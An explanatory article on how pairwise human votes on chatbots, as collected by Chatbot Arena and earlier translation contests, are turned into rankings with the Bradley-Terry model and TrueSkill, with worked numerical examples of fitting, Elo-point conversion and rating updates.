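# Ranking chatbots from pairwise human judgements with TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry

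## Why do pairwise votes on chatbots need a rating model?

A pairwise preference test compares chatbots by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Researchers must then combine thousands or millions of these votes into a ranking. Two statistical methods for doing this are the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Researchers have applied both to chatbots, sometimes to the same votes, and the two methods sometimes produce different rankings or different estimates of how certain a ranking is.

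### The test and its table

The best-known test of this kind runs on Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two chatbots without naming them. An undecided visitor can keep chatting with both. The visitor then votes for one of the chatbots, for a tie, or for neither answer being good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that nobody can judge a chatbot by its reputation, because the site reveals the names only after the vote.

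Smaller tests use a fixed list of prompts and paid annotators. *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2020) gives an example in which one chatbot answered the prompt "what is immoral?" with "the fact that you have a child" and another with "it is a sin". One of three annotators preferred the second reply, and the other two called it a tie. A vote is one person's judgement of one pair of answers. Many such tests also include answers written by people as a baseline, so "system" is a better word than "chatbot" for each competitor.

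Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that people are less reliable at placing a thing on an absolute scale, such as a mark out of five, than at telling two things apart. Each annotator brings a personal bias to the scale, the first system an annotator sees can influence later marks, and standards shift over time, so researchers often have to re-rate old systems alongside new ones. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give a more practical reason for using pairs: it is hard to set one grading standard for a large and changing crowd. However, comparing a whole set of systems in pairs takes more work, and a vote doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was.

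The test produces a table of win, loss and tie counts for each pair of systems. Here is an invented example with four systems. Alder and Dogwood never met because the organisers retired Dogwood, an old system, before Alder arrived. Some other pairs never met either.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder – Birch | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Birch – Cedar | 27 | 18 | 5 |
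| Cedar – Dogwood | 72 | 18 | 10 |

Lopsided tables like this are normal. The Arena's operators change how often each system appears as they add and remove systems, and Chiang and colleagues deliberately concentrated votes on pairs of systems similar in quality, where the outcome is least certain. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes on some 50 systems, which form about 1,225 possible pairs.

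### Two simple tallies and how they fail

The obvious score is the win rate, which is wins divided by wins plus losses, leaving out ties. Alder won 60 of its 90 decided votes, or 67%. Cedar also won 67%, with 18 wins against Birch and 72 against Dogwood out of 135 decided votes. Birch won 57 of 135, or 42%, and Dogwood won 20%. Cedar therefore ties Alder for first place and stands 25 points above Birch, even though voters who compared Birch and Cedar directly preferred Birch by 27 to 18. Cedar's win rate is higher because two thirds of its decided votes were against Dogwood, the weakest system in the table, while two thirds of Birch's were against Alder.

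People who rank translation software faced this problem long before anyone ranked chatbots. In the yearly contest held by the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), human judges compare translations of the same sentence. *Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) recounts how the contest's scoring rule kept changing. The original rule counted a tie as a full success for both sides. In 2011 Ondřej Bojar and colleagues showed the flaw in this rule by imagining two equally good systems, A and B, where each wins a third of the time and the rest are ties, so both score 2/3. If someone then enters an exact copy of B, the copy and the original always tie, so B's expected score rises to 5/6 while A's stays at 2/3.

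Bojar's group proposed dropping ties, which gives the win rate used above. A year later, Adam Lopez objected that a system could still score lower just because it met good opponents more often than its rivals did. This had happened in the contest. The organisers used to include human reference translations among the machine ones, and judges clearly preferred them, so a system lost ground if it happened to be paired with them often. The 2012 organisers removed the references. Hopkins and May thought this treated only the symptom, and that if a scoring method can't handle uneven pairings, the method should be changed instead of the data.

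They did not overstate the problem, though. If the organisers pair systems at random, chance differences in the opponents each system faces even out as votes accumulate, and Lopez had not shown that these differences did real damage. But Chatbot Arena pairs systems unevenly on purpose, so collecting more votes in the same way will not even them out.

A different tally counts how many opponents each system beats. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) used one alongside other scores in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* and called it the system win count. A system that beats two others scores two, however many votes each contest took. A weak opponent can then add only one point, even if it appears five hundred times, but the tally doesn't record the margin of each win.

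A thought experiment by Hopkins and May shows that counting wins hides the size of the gaps between systems. Three systems, close1, close2 and close3, are almost equally good, in that order, and a fourth, terrific, is far better than all of them. If each pair received 100 votes, with no ties, terrific might beat each of the others 90 to 10. Close1 might beat close2 by 51 to 49 and close3 by 52 to 48, and close2 might beat close3 by 51 to 49. The four systems would then beat 3, 2, 1 and 0 opponents, which makes them look evenly spaced, but their shares of the vote would be 90%, 38%, 37% and 36%. If two of the people who chose close1 over close2 had voted the other way, those two systems would have swapped places.

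A bare ranking has the same defect. Suppose one method puts close3 directly behind terrific, ahead of close1 and close2, and another puts close1 ahead of terrific. Most people would forgive the first mistake but not the second. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree, still gives the second a higher score, 0.8 against 0.4, because fewer places have changed.

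### One hidden number per system

Both models assume that each system has a single, unobserved quality score, and that the difference between two systems' scores determines the chance that a voter will prefer one to the other. The chance is even when the scores are equal, and as the difference grows, the chance that the voter prefers the higher-scored system approaches certainty without reaching it. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best account for all the votes together, so a win over a strong system counts for more than a win over a weak one.

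The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the reasoning in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which included handwriting specimens among its examples. A person who compares the same two specimens on different days does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value. The closer two specimens' typical values are, the more often these fluctuations reverse the verdict. This inconsistency makes it possible to estimate how far apart two specimens are on the scale from the share of judgements that favour one of them.

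This idea corrects the ranking in the invented table. Voters favoured Alder over Birch by 2 to 1, Birch over Cedar by 3 to 2, and Cedar over Dogwood by 4 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these odds multiply along the chain, so Alder should beat Dogwood by 12 to 1, although no voter compared them. The same arithmetic gives the odds for the other missing pairs. If every pair received the same number of votes, Alder would win about 78% of its decided votes, Birch 60%, Cedar 48% and Dogwood 14%. Cedar, which had shared first place, drops to third.

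A rating model can put chatbots on one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them all. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives the example of a taste test of four versions of one product. One pair of versions had 140 comparisons, four pairs had between 54 and 63, and the last pair had none. All four versions could still go on one scale because the two in the last pair had each been compared with the other two. If the versions had formed two groups that were never compared with each other, the votes could not have shown how one group ranked against the other.

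The other drawback of a rating model is its rigidity. Giving every pair its own win probability would take 1,225 numbers for 50 systems. A model with one rating per system needs only 49, because only the differences between ratings matter and one rating can be fixed at zero. But as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains, such a model cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Real votes do contain cycles. The organisers of the 2015 WMT translation contest, who credited Lopez with pointing them out in 2012, called a total ranking "somewhat bogus" and sorted the systems into clusters instead. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, however, the one-number model usually fitted well. When it failed, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

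Hopkins and May define a system's ability, the hidden number, relative to a stock of texts and a population of judges. One translation program may be excellent on travel documents and terrible on news, and lawyers may want something different from what web users want. Likewise, a different mix of prompts or voters could change a chatbot's number even if the chatbot stayed the same.

### Likelihood, belief and error bars

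To find the hidden numbers, and to say how far to trust them, both models need a few statistical terms.

Likelihood is the chance of the observed votes if the hidden numbers had certain values. Suppose three people compare Alder and Birch; the first two choose Alder and the third chooses Birch. If Alder's chance of winning any one vote is a half, the chance of that sequence is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. If it is two thirds, the chance is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.148. At nine tenths it falls to 0.081. Two thirds gives the highest likelihood of any value, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The standard way to fit Bradley-Terry is to find the maximum-likelihood values for every system at once.

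TrueSkill uses the votes to update a prior, which is a belief about how plausible each possible value is, into a posterior, which is the same belief after the votes. Microsoft Research explains that the update multiplies the old belief in each value by the probability of the observed outcome at that value. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose Alder's chance can only be a half or two thirds, and both are equally plausible at the start. The three votes above shift the balance only to 46% against 54%, while the 60–30 result in the table shifts it to about 164 to 1 in favour of two thirds.

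A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if somebody collected the votes again. For a simple share it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of votes. Alder's 60 out of 90 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and four times as many votes would halve it. The formula treats the votes as independent, so it tends to understate the error if the same few people cast many of them.

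A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 57% to 76%. Bradley did the equivalent for the taste test, expressing the four qualities as shares that add up to one. The first version's share was 0.108, with an interval from 0.080 to 0.137.

The 95% in a confidence interval means that if people repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. It is easy to misread as the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. A posterior interval does give that probability, provided the model and the prior are accepted, because it is a range that holds 95% of the posterior belief. Most people want this second meaning, but it requires somebody to choose a prior. With ninety votes and a prior that favours no value over another, the two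 intervals for Alder against Birch are nearly the same, but with three votes the choice of prior can determine much of the answer.

### From handwriting to chatbots

Thurstone's 1927 paper began this line of work, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out what is now called the Bradley-Terry model at almost the same time, for chess tournaments. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the field then saw little development for nearly 25 years. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952. Their small example used roast pork from pigs on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, and they disagreed.

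Arpad Elo devised a chess rating system in 1959, and the world chess federation adopted it in 1970. The system adjusts two players' ratings after each game, by more when the result is a surprise. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, identify its underlying model as a version of Thurstone's or as Bradley-Terry, depending on which probability curve it uses. Elo's system had no measure of uncertainty about each player's skill, so chess organisers called a rating provisional until the player had completed about 20 games. Mark Glickman's Glicko system added such a measure in 1999 by giving each player a mean and a variance. TrueSkill adopted that idea and added support for draws, teams and games with more than two sides. Microsoft had posted the details of TrueSkill for Xbox Live by November 2005, as Maragos (2005) reported in *Microsoft Discusses TrueSkill Ranking System*, and the scientific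 paper followed in 2006.

The method reached language technology through the translation contests. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) adapted TrueSkill to the judges' comparisons in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, partly because win-loss ratios don't account for how hard each match was. The contest used this adaptation for its official rankings in 2014 and 2015. In 2020, Lee and colleagues applied both TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry to chatbots, fitting them to the same votes.

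Chatbot Arena first published Elo scores, then replaced them with Bradley-Terry estimates, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation. By the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out in 2025, the site had collected more than 3 million votes.

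## How does Bradley-Terry turn votes into a ranking?

### One formula, written two ways

The Bradley-Terry model gives every system a positive number, its worth, written λ (lambda). The chance that a voter prefers system i to system j is i's share of their combined worth:

P(i beats j) = λi / (λi + λj)

A system with a worth of 3 should win three out of four votes against a system with a worth of 1, because the ratio of their worths is the odds, here 3 to 1. This is why odds multiply along a chain, as they did from Alder to Dogwood.

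Most software works with the natural logarithm of the worth. This is the system's strength, written θ (theta), and it can be any number, positive or negative. The same formula then depends on the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula doesn't account for ties, so anyone who fits it needs a rule for them. The simplest is to count each tie as half a win for both systems.

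Doubling every worth leaves the probabilities unchanged because the 2 cancels, and so does adding the same constant to every strength. The votes therefore determine only the differences between strengths, and somebody has to choose the zero point. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, makes the worths add up to one. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, makes them multiply to one, which is the same as making the strengths add up to zero. A system's worth is then its odds of beating an average system. A third option is to fix one system's score as a reference. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, report that Chatbot Arena fixed the model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points.

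The choice of rule affects the published strengths but not the order of the systems or any win probability. Under the zero-sum rule, adding a weak system to the table raises every other system's strength, even if there are no new votes comparing those other systems.

### What the fit has to achieve

Take three invented systems and 70 votes, with no ties.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
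|---|---|---|
| Elm – Fir | 12 | 8 |
| Elm – Hazel | 7 | 3 |
| Fir – Hazel | 32 | 8 |

Elm won 19 of its 30 votes (63%), Fir 40 of 60 (67%) and Hazel 11 of 50 (22%).

For any set of worths, the likelihood is the product of 70 probabilities, one for each vote. The product is tiny and awkward to handle, so statisticians take its logarithm, which turns it into a sum and has its peak in the same place:

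log-likelihood = Σ wij × ln[λi / (λi + λj)]

Here wij is the number of votes for i over j, and the sum runs over every pair in both directions. If all three systems were equal, each vote would have a probability of one half, and the log-likelihood would be 70 × ln(1/2), or −48.5. Fitting the model means finding the worths that bring the log-likelihood as close to zero as possible. Plotted against the strengths, the log-likelihood has only one peak, so the fit can't settle on a lower one.

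At the peak, a small change to any one strength makes no difference. Suppose Elm's strength rises slightly. For each vote that Elm won, the logarithm of the probability rises at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the chance that the model gave Elm in that vote. For each vote that Elm lost, it falls at a rate of p. Added up over all of Elm's votes, the net rate is Elm's number of wins minus the sum of its win probabilities. At the peak this must be zero, and the same goes for every other system:

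Wi = Σ nij × P(i beats j)

Wi is the number of votes that system i won, and nij is the number of votes between i and j. In words, each system's expected wins must equal its observed wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) credits this form of the result to the statistician Stephen Fienberg.

### Fitting three systems by hand

The condition does not give the worths directly, because each one depends on the others. Zermelo's solution was to put the first formula into the condition and rearrange it so that λi stands alone on the left:

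new λi = Wi / Σ [nij / (λi + λj)]

Start with any positive worths, compute the right-hand side for each system, and repeat with the new values until they stop changing.

If every worth starts at 1, every λi + λj is 2. Elm's new worth is 19 / (20/2 + 10/2), or 1.27. Fir's is 40/30, or 1.33, and Hazel's is 11/25, or 0.44. Each is twice the chatbot's win rate, because all its opponents started with the same worth. Dividing all three by 0.44 returns Hazel to 1 and gives Fir 3.03 and Elm 2.88.

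The second round uses those values, so it accounts for which opponents each system faced. Elm's sum is 20/(2.88 + 3.03) + 10/(2.88 + 1) = 5.96, so its new worth is 19/5.96 = 3.19. Fir's new worth is 3.01 and Hazel's is 0.88. After rescaling, Elm overtakes Fir, 3.62 to 3.42.

| Round | Elm | Fir | Hazel | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | −48.52 |
| 1 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 1 | −40.40 |
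| 2 | 3.62 | 3.42 | 1 | −40.15 |
| 3 | 3.87 | 3.43 | 1 | −40.11 |
| Final | 4.13 | 3.42 | 1 | −40.09 |

The final worths give Elm a 54.7% chance of beating Fir and an 80.5% chance of beating Hazel, and they give Fir a 77.4% chance of beating Hazel. The observed shares were 60%, 70% and 80%, so the model reproduces none of the three results exactly, but it does reproduce each chatbot's total wins. For example, Elm's expected wins are 10.95 from 20 votes against Fir and 8.05 from 10 votes against Hazel, which add up to 19, the number it won.

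Hunter explains why the log-likelihood rises in every round. The logarithms of λi + λj make the problem hard because each depends on the worths of two systems. Hunter replaces each logarithm with a straight line that touches it at the current worths. The resulting function equals the log-likelihood at the current worths and lies at or below it everywhere else. It also splits into separate parts, one for each system, and its peak is at Zermelo's update. Moving to that peak can't lower the log-likelihood, which is never below the simpler function. Statisticians call this a minorisation-maximisation, or MM, algorithm. Hunter used the same method to fit versions of the model that allow for ties, home advantage or contests with more than two competitors.

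Zermelo's method is reliable but can be slow. Newman rearranged the same condition differently:

new λi = Σ [wij × λj / (λi + λj)] / Σ [wji / (λi + λj)]

Newman's version reaches the same answer, sometimes more than a hundred times faster. In a test with 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games, it came close to the maximum after two rounds. The speed depends on using each new worth as soon as it is calculated. Fang and colleagues warn that if all the worths are updated at once, the method may never settle when the systems fall into two groups and nearly all comparisons are between systems from different groups. Ordinary logistic regression software can also fit the model, because the model's second form is a logistic regression in which each vote is a row of data with +1 for one system and −1 for the other.

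### When counting wins is enough

In a balanced schedule, where every pair of systems receives the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks systems in the same order as a simple count of wins. Suppose the fit makes Elm stronger than Fir. Elm then has a better chance than Fir of beating any third system, and a better than even chance of beating Fir itself. With equal numbers of votes, Elm's expected wins must exceed Fir's. The fit makes each system's expected wins equal its observed wins, so Elm must have won more votes. Bradley-Terry can still add the distances between systems to the ranking.

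The proof fails when the schedule is unbalanced, because two systems' expected wins are then sums over different opponents. Fir won more votes than Elm and had a higher win rate, but Elm's estimated strength was higher. Most of Fir's votes were against the weakest system, as Cedar's were in the earlier table.

Butler and Whelan suggest reporting the share of votes each system would be expected to win on a balanced schedule, which is 68% for Elm, 61% for Fir and 21% for Hazel. Hamilton and colleagues describe how to get the same figures by adjusting each system's number of votes for the difficulty of its opponents. Elm's 30 votes count as 28 "effective matches" because its opponents were stronger than average, and Fir's 60 count as 65. Dividing Elm's 19 wins by 28 and Fir's 40 wins by 65 again gives about 68% and 61%. They show that expected wins must equal observed wins if the two ways of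 scoring are to agree for every system.

A drawback of the same condition is that, once the number of votes for each pair is fixed, the strengths depend only on each system's total wins, whichever opponents it beat. Suppose Fir had beaten Elm by 11 to 9, Elm had won all 10 of its votes against Hazel, and Fir had beaten Hazel by 29 to 11. Elm, Fir and Hazel would still have 19, 40 and 11 wins, so the fit would be identical. Elm would still rank above Fir, with a 54.7% chance of beating it, even though Fir won most of the votes between them.

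If the model is right, this loses nothing, because the extra detail is noise. But if voters really prefer Fir's answers when they see them beside Elm's, the strengths can't reflect that. Hamilton and colleagues go through a 1963 proof by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber that Bradley-Terry is the only model of its kind in which total wins carry all the information about the strengths. With any other probability curve, it can matter which opponents a system beat.

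### When there is no answer

Requiring expected wins to equal observed wins can introduce bias when there are few results. Hamilton and colleagues make this point in reply to a 1984 defence of the rule, which asks how anyone could claim, from the results alone, that a team should have expected to win more games than it did. If a new chatbot loses its first ten votes, for example, its expected wins must be zero, so its worth must be zero and its strength minus infinity. The model then predicts, from only ten votes, that the chatbot will never win. Similarly, a chatbot that wins every vote gets a strength of plus infinity.

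Lester Ford worked out in 1957 when the likelihood has a single maximum. However you divide the systems into two groups, some system in each group must have beaten a system in the other at least once. Hunter describes the two ways this can fail. If the groups never met, the votes give no basis for ranking one against the other. If one group won every vote between them, doubling the worth of every system in that group always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum.

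Butler and Whelan illustrate the second failure with four teams. Teams a and b each beat the other once, as do c and d, and in the only other game a beats c. Every team has at least one win and one loss, but no finite estimate exists because the {a, b} side won the only game between the two pairs. The model gives b a 100% chance of beating d, although they have never met. Real data can fail in the same way. When Hunter fitted an extension of the model to the 36 NASCAR races of 2002, he had to leave out four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered.

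Software may not flag the problem. Butler and Whelan say that when a fitting program reaches its maximum number of rounds, it is usually because some of the estimates do not exist.

The common repair is to add a mild assumption that no system is infinitely good or bad. Newman's version assumes that, before any votes, a system's chance of beating an average system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each system two imaginary votes against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Zermelo's update becomes:

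new λi = (1 + Wi) / (2/(λi + 1) + Σ [nij / (λi + λj)])

If the new chatbot's ten defeats were all against average systems, its estimated chance of beating such a system is now 1 in 12, or about 8%, instead of zero. After a hundred straight defeats, it would be 1 in 102. The imaginary votes barely change the estimates for systems that already have many votes both for and against them. In the example, they cut Elm's chance of beating Fir from 54.7% to 54.1%.

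Other repairs work in much the same way. A ridge penalty subtracts a small multiple of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood, and Fang and colleagues note that this is equivalent to putting a bell-curve prior on the strengths. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) give the worths a gamma prior, a standard distribution for positive numbers. This prior adds one constant to the numerator of Zermelo's update and another to the denominator.

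All of these produce finite numbers even for groups of chatbots that were never compared with each other. But they centre each group on the same average, so a ranking across the two groups assumes, without any votes to support it, that the groups are equally good overall.

### From strengths to Elo points

Leaderboards rarely print strengths such as 1.42. They usually stretch them to resemble chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For strengths in natural logarithms, the conversion is:

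points = base + (400 / ln 10) × θ

The multiplier is about 174. With Hazel fixed at 1,000, Elm has 1,247 points and Fir 1,214. A lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Elm's 33-point lead over Fir gives the same 54.7% as before. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, so the weaker system wins more than one vote in three.

Huang and colleagues give the Arena's conversion as 400 times the strength, plus constants. This formula produces chess-style points only if the strengths are logarithms to base 10. With natural logarithms, Elm's 33-point lead would become 76 points, and the chess formula would then give Elm a 61% chance of winning. The ranking would be the same either way.

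### A fit is different from a running score

Because of these units, people often call Bradley-Terry scores "Elo scores", but the Elo method calculates scores differently. After each vote, the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's chance of winning, calculated from the ratings before the vote, and K is a fixed step size, such as 32.

The factor 1 − p also appeared in the fitting condition, where it is the rate at which the log-likelihood rises with the winner's strength. Fang and colleagues therefore describe an Elo update as one small uphill step on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, using a single vote. Both methods use the same model, but Elo uses each vote only once, while a full fit uses all the votes repeatedly until it reaches the maximum.

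When ratings are updated after each vote, the order of the votes can change the ranking. For example, Elm and Fir both start at 1,000 points, and each beats the other once. If Elm wins first, it moves to 1,016 and Fir drops to 984. Fir's win is then slightly unexpected and earns it 17.5 points, so Fir finishes on 1,001.5 and Elm on 998.5. If Fir wins first, the final scores are reversed. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same two votes rates the systems equally in either order, because the likelihood is a product and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

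Aczel and colleagues add that gradient methods of this kind, though widely used, aren't guaranteed to reach the best fit, as the MM algorithm is. Fang and colleagues are less critical of gradient methods that use all the votes at every step, which do reach the best fit if it exists and the step size is well chosen. Elo with a fixed K doesn't settle, because every new vote moves the two chatbots' ratings, however many votes came before.

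## How does TrueSkill turn the same votes into a ranking?

TrueSkill, like Elo, can update its ratings after every vote, but a win or a loss changes a system's rating a lot when the system has few votes and very little when it has many.

### Skill, performance and the draw margin

TrueSkill represents each system's estimated skill as a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean, μ (mu), is the centre of the curve, and the standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures the uncertainty about the skill. On Xbox Live, every newcomer started with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.33), so the 95% range for a new player's skill was about 8 to 42.

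Herbrich and colleagues assume that a system's performance varies from one comparison to the next. It follows another normal distribution, centred on the system's skill, whose standard deviation is the performance noise, β (beta). For a chatbot, performance means how good one answer looks to one voter, much like Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. The system with the better performance wins if the gap exceeds the draw margin, ε (epsilon); otherwise the vote is a tie.

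If somebody knew both skills exactly, the chance that system i beats system j would be:

P(i beats j) = Φ((si − sj − ε) / (√2 × β))

Here s is a system's skill, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below x. The √2 appears because both performances vary, so their difference has a variance of 2β². With no draw margin, a system whose skill is β higher than its opponent's has a 76% chance of winning. *The Math Behind TrueSkill* (Moser, 2010) rounds this to 80% and describes β as the width of one link in a "skill chain".

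In practice nobody knows the skills, so the uncertainty about them adds to the noise:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μi − μj − ε) / c), where c² = 2β² + σi² + σj²

The starting values of 25 and 8.33 are arbitrary. As with Bradley-Terry strengths, only the differences between skills matter. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) notes that only the ratio of β to the starting σ matters. Xbox Live set β to half the starting σ, or 4.17.

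The draw margin, ε, comes from the share of ties the organisers expect between two equal systems. That share equals 2Φ(ε / (√2 × β)) − 1. On the Xbox scale, a 10% share of ties gives a margin of 0.74 points, and a 30% share gives 2.27.

### The update after one vote

After a win, the winner's mean rises, the loser's mean falls, and both uncertainties shrink:

new μ of the winner = μW + (σW² / c) × v

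new μ of the loser = μL − (σL² / c) × v

new σ² of either system = σ² × (1 − (σ² / c²) × w)

The correction factors v and w depend on how surprising the result was. Let x = (μW − μL − ε) / c, so that Φ(x) is the chance that the model gave to this result before the vote. Then:

v = φ(x) / Φ(x)

w = v × (v + x)

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. When a clear favourite wins, v is close to zero and the means hardly move. The bigger the upset, the larger v becomes. The other factor, w, always lies between 0 and 1, so a vote never increases σ.

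Suppose Elm and Fir both start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, β is 4.17, there are no ties, and skills don't drift. Elm wins the first vote. Then c² = 2 × 17.36 + 2 × 69.44 = 173.6, so c is 13.18. The means are equal, so x is 0, v is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798, and w is 0.637. Elm's mean rises and Fir's falls by 69.44 / 13.18 × 0.798, or 4.2 points. Each σ² shrinks to 74.5% of what it was, so each σ falls to 7.19.

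| Votes so far | Elm's μ | Fir's μ | σ of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.33 |
| Elm wins | 29.2 | 20.8 | 7.19 |
| Elm wins, then Elm wins again | 31.0 | 19.0 | 6.56 |
| Elm wins, then Fir wins | 23.5 | 26.5 | 6.08 |

After the first vote, the model gives Elm a 76% chance of winning the second. The chance would be 92% if the skills were certain to be 29.2 and 20.8, but σ is still large after one vote, which brings the prediction closer to 50%. Because Elm is expected to win, a second Elm win moves each mean by only 1.8 points, while a Fir win moves each by 5.7 and reduces σ more. If Fir wins, it finishes ahead even though each chatbot has one win, so the order of the votes can affect the ranking, as it can in Elo.

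TrueSkill, unlike Elo, changes the winner's and loser's ratings by equal amounts only if their uncertainties are equal. Suppose a newcomer beats an established system that has the same μ of 25 but a σ of only 1. The newcomer gains 5.4 points and the established system loses 0.08.

TrueSkill uses different versions of v and w for a tie. A tie pulls the two means towards each other, by more if they were further apart, and leaves them unchanged if they were equal. It still shrinks σ, sometimes by more than a win does. With the default settings of Heungsub Lee's Python package, which assume 10% ties and a little drift, a first win moves two newcomers to 29.4 and 20.6 and reduces σ to 7.17. A tie leaves both at 25 but reduces σ to 6.46, because it confines the performance gap to a narrow band around zero, while a win allows any gap above the draw margin.

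### What the calculation leaves out

These formulas approximate the exact calculation, which Winn's *Inferring the players' skills* works through for a game between two players. Before the game, the belief about the winner's skill is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the chance of winning at each level of skill, which rises along an S-shaped curve. The product is skewed, so it is no longer a normal distribution. Describing it takes four numbers instead of two, and each further game adds two more.

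TrueSkill replaces the lopsided curve with a normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. After one vote between two systems, the new μ and σ are therefore exact, and only the shape of the curve is wrong. But the next update starts from that wrong shape, so small errors can build up.

The calculation also drops the correlations between systems. If Elm beats Fir and Fir later turns out to be better than it seemed, Elm probably is too. In the worked example, the exact correlation between the two skills after the first vote is 0.34, but TrueSkill keeps only a μ and a σ for each system and treats the skills as independent again. If Fir goes on to beat several strong systems, a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes would raise Elm's strength as well, but TrueSkill would leave Elm's μ unchanged.

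Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, object that information moves only from the past to the future in both Elo and TrueSkill, which makes the early estimates unreliable. Dangauthier and colleagues had already developed a remedy, also called TrueSkill Through Time. They go through the same results repeatedly, removing each result's old effect before adding the new one so that no result counts twice. Once the estimates stop changing, the order of the results no longer matters. Processing 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006 took them less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, so speed is not much of a reason to prefer the one-pass version for a finished set of votes.

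### Features designed for games

The basic model treats each skill as fixed. Winn recounts in *Allowing the skills to vary* that when Microsoft tried the system on test players, this assumption left some players' ratings stuck at low values even though the players had improved a lot. By then σ was so small that new wins could hardly move μ.

Before each comparison, TrueSkill adds τ² to each player's σ², where τ (tau) is the drift noise, to allow for the possibility that the player's skill has changed since the last game. Winn shows the effect with 100 simulated players, one of whom improves in steps while the others stay the same. The estimate of the improving player's skill falls far behind without drift noise, but follows much more closely with it.

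Xbox Live set τ to a hundredth of the starting σ. This adds very little variance per game, but over 10,000 games it adds as much as a newcomer starts with, and it stops σ from shrinking to zero. A fixed version of a chatbot doesn't get better with practice, so there is less reason to use drift noise unless the developers keep changing the system under the same name.

Xbox leaderboards ranked players by a cautious score, μ − 3σ, instead of by μ. Herbrich and colleagues wanted the top of the leaderboard to contain only players who were highly skilled with high certainty. A newcomer's score is 25 − 25 = 0. After the first vote in the worked example, Elm's score is 7.6 and Fir's is −0.8. Only about 0.1% of a normally distributed belief lies below this score, although Herbrich and colleagues call it the 1% lower quantile.

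The cautious score can rank a system below one that is probably worse. If one system has μ = 30 and σ = 2 and another has μ = 28 and σ = 1, their scores are 24 and 25. The first system ranks lower, even though it has an 81% chance of being better. This scoring encourages people on a gaming service to keep playing, because more games reduce σ, but it holds back new systems on a chatbot leaderboard.

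Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill against Elo on thousands of results from trials of the shooting game Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. In games between small teams, Elo was slightly better. They also tested each method on the fifth of the games that the other rated most evenly matched. In the one-against-one games, TrueSkill was then wrong 31% of the time and Elo 41%. The Elo ratings used a fixed K of 24, so the test shows the value of adjustable steps, but not how TrueSkill compares with a full Bradley-Terry fit.

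### The version for translation contests

Sakaguchi and colleagues had to remove some of the features designed for games when they adapted TrueSkill for the WMT contest. The translation systems stayed the same throughout the judging, so the latest votes deserved no extra weight. They set τ to zero, started every system at μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, and used a draw margin of 0.25. They also made the performance noise grow with the number of votes, |A|:

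β = 0.025 × |A| × σ²

With the starting σ, this gives a β of 6.25 for 1,000 votes and about 156 for 25,000. Both are at least twelve times the starting σ, compared with half the starting σ on Xbox, so each vote has a much smaller effect. A newcomer's first win moves its mean by about 50% of its starting σ with the Xbox settings, but by only about 5% with the setting for 1,000 votes. When every step is small, the expected result of a vote depends less on which votes came just before it, so the order of the votes matters less.

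The paper's formula for w after a tie lacks a square that the original has, so anyone who programs the method from the paper will want to check it. The paper's experiments used Lee's package.

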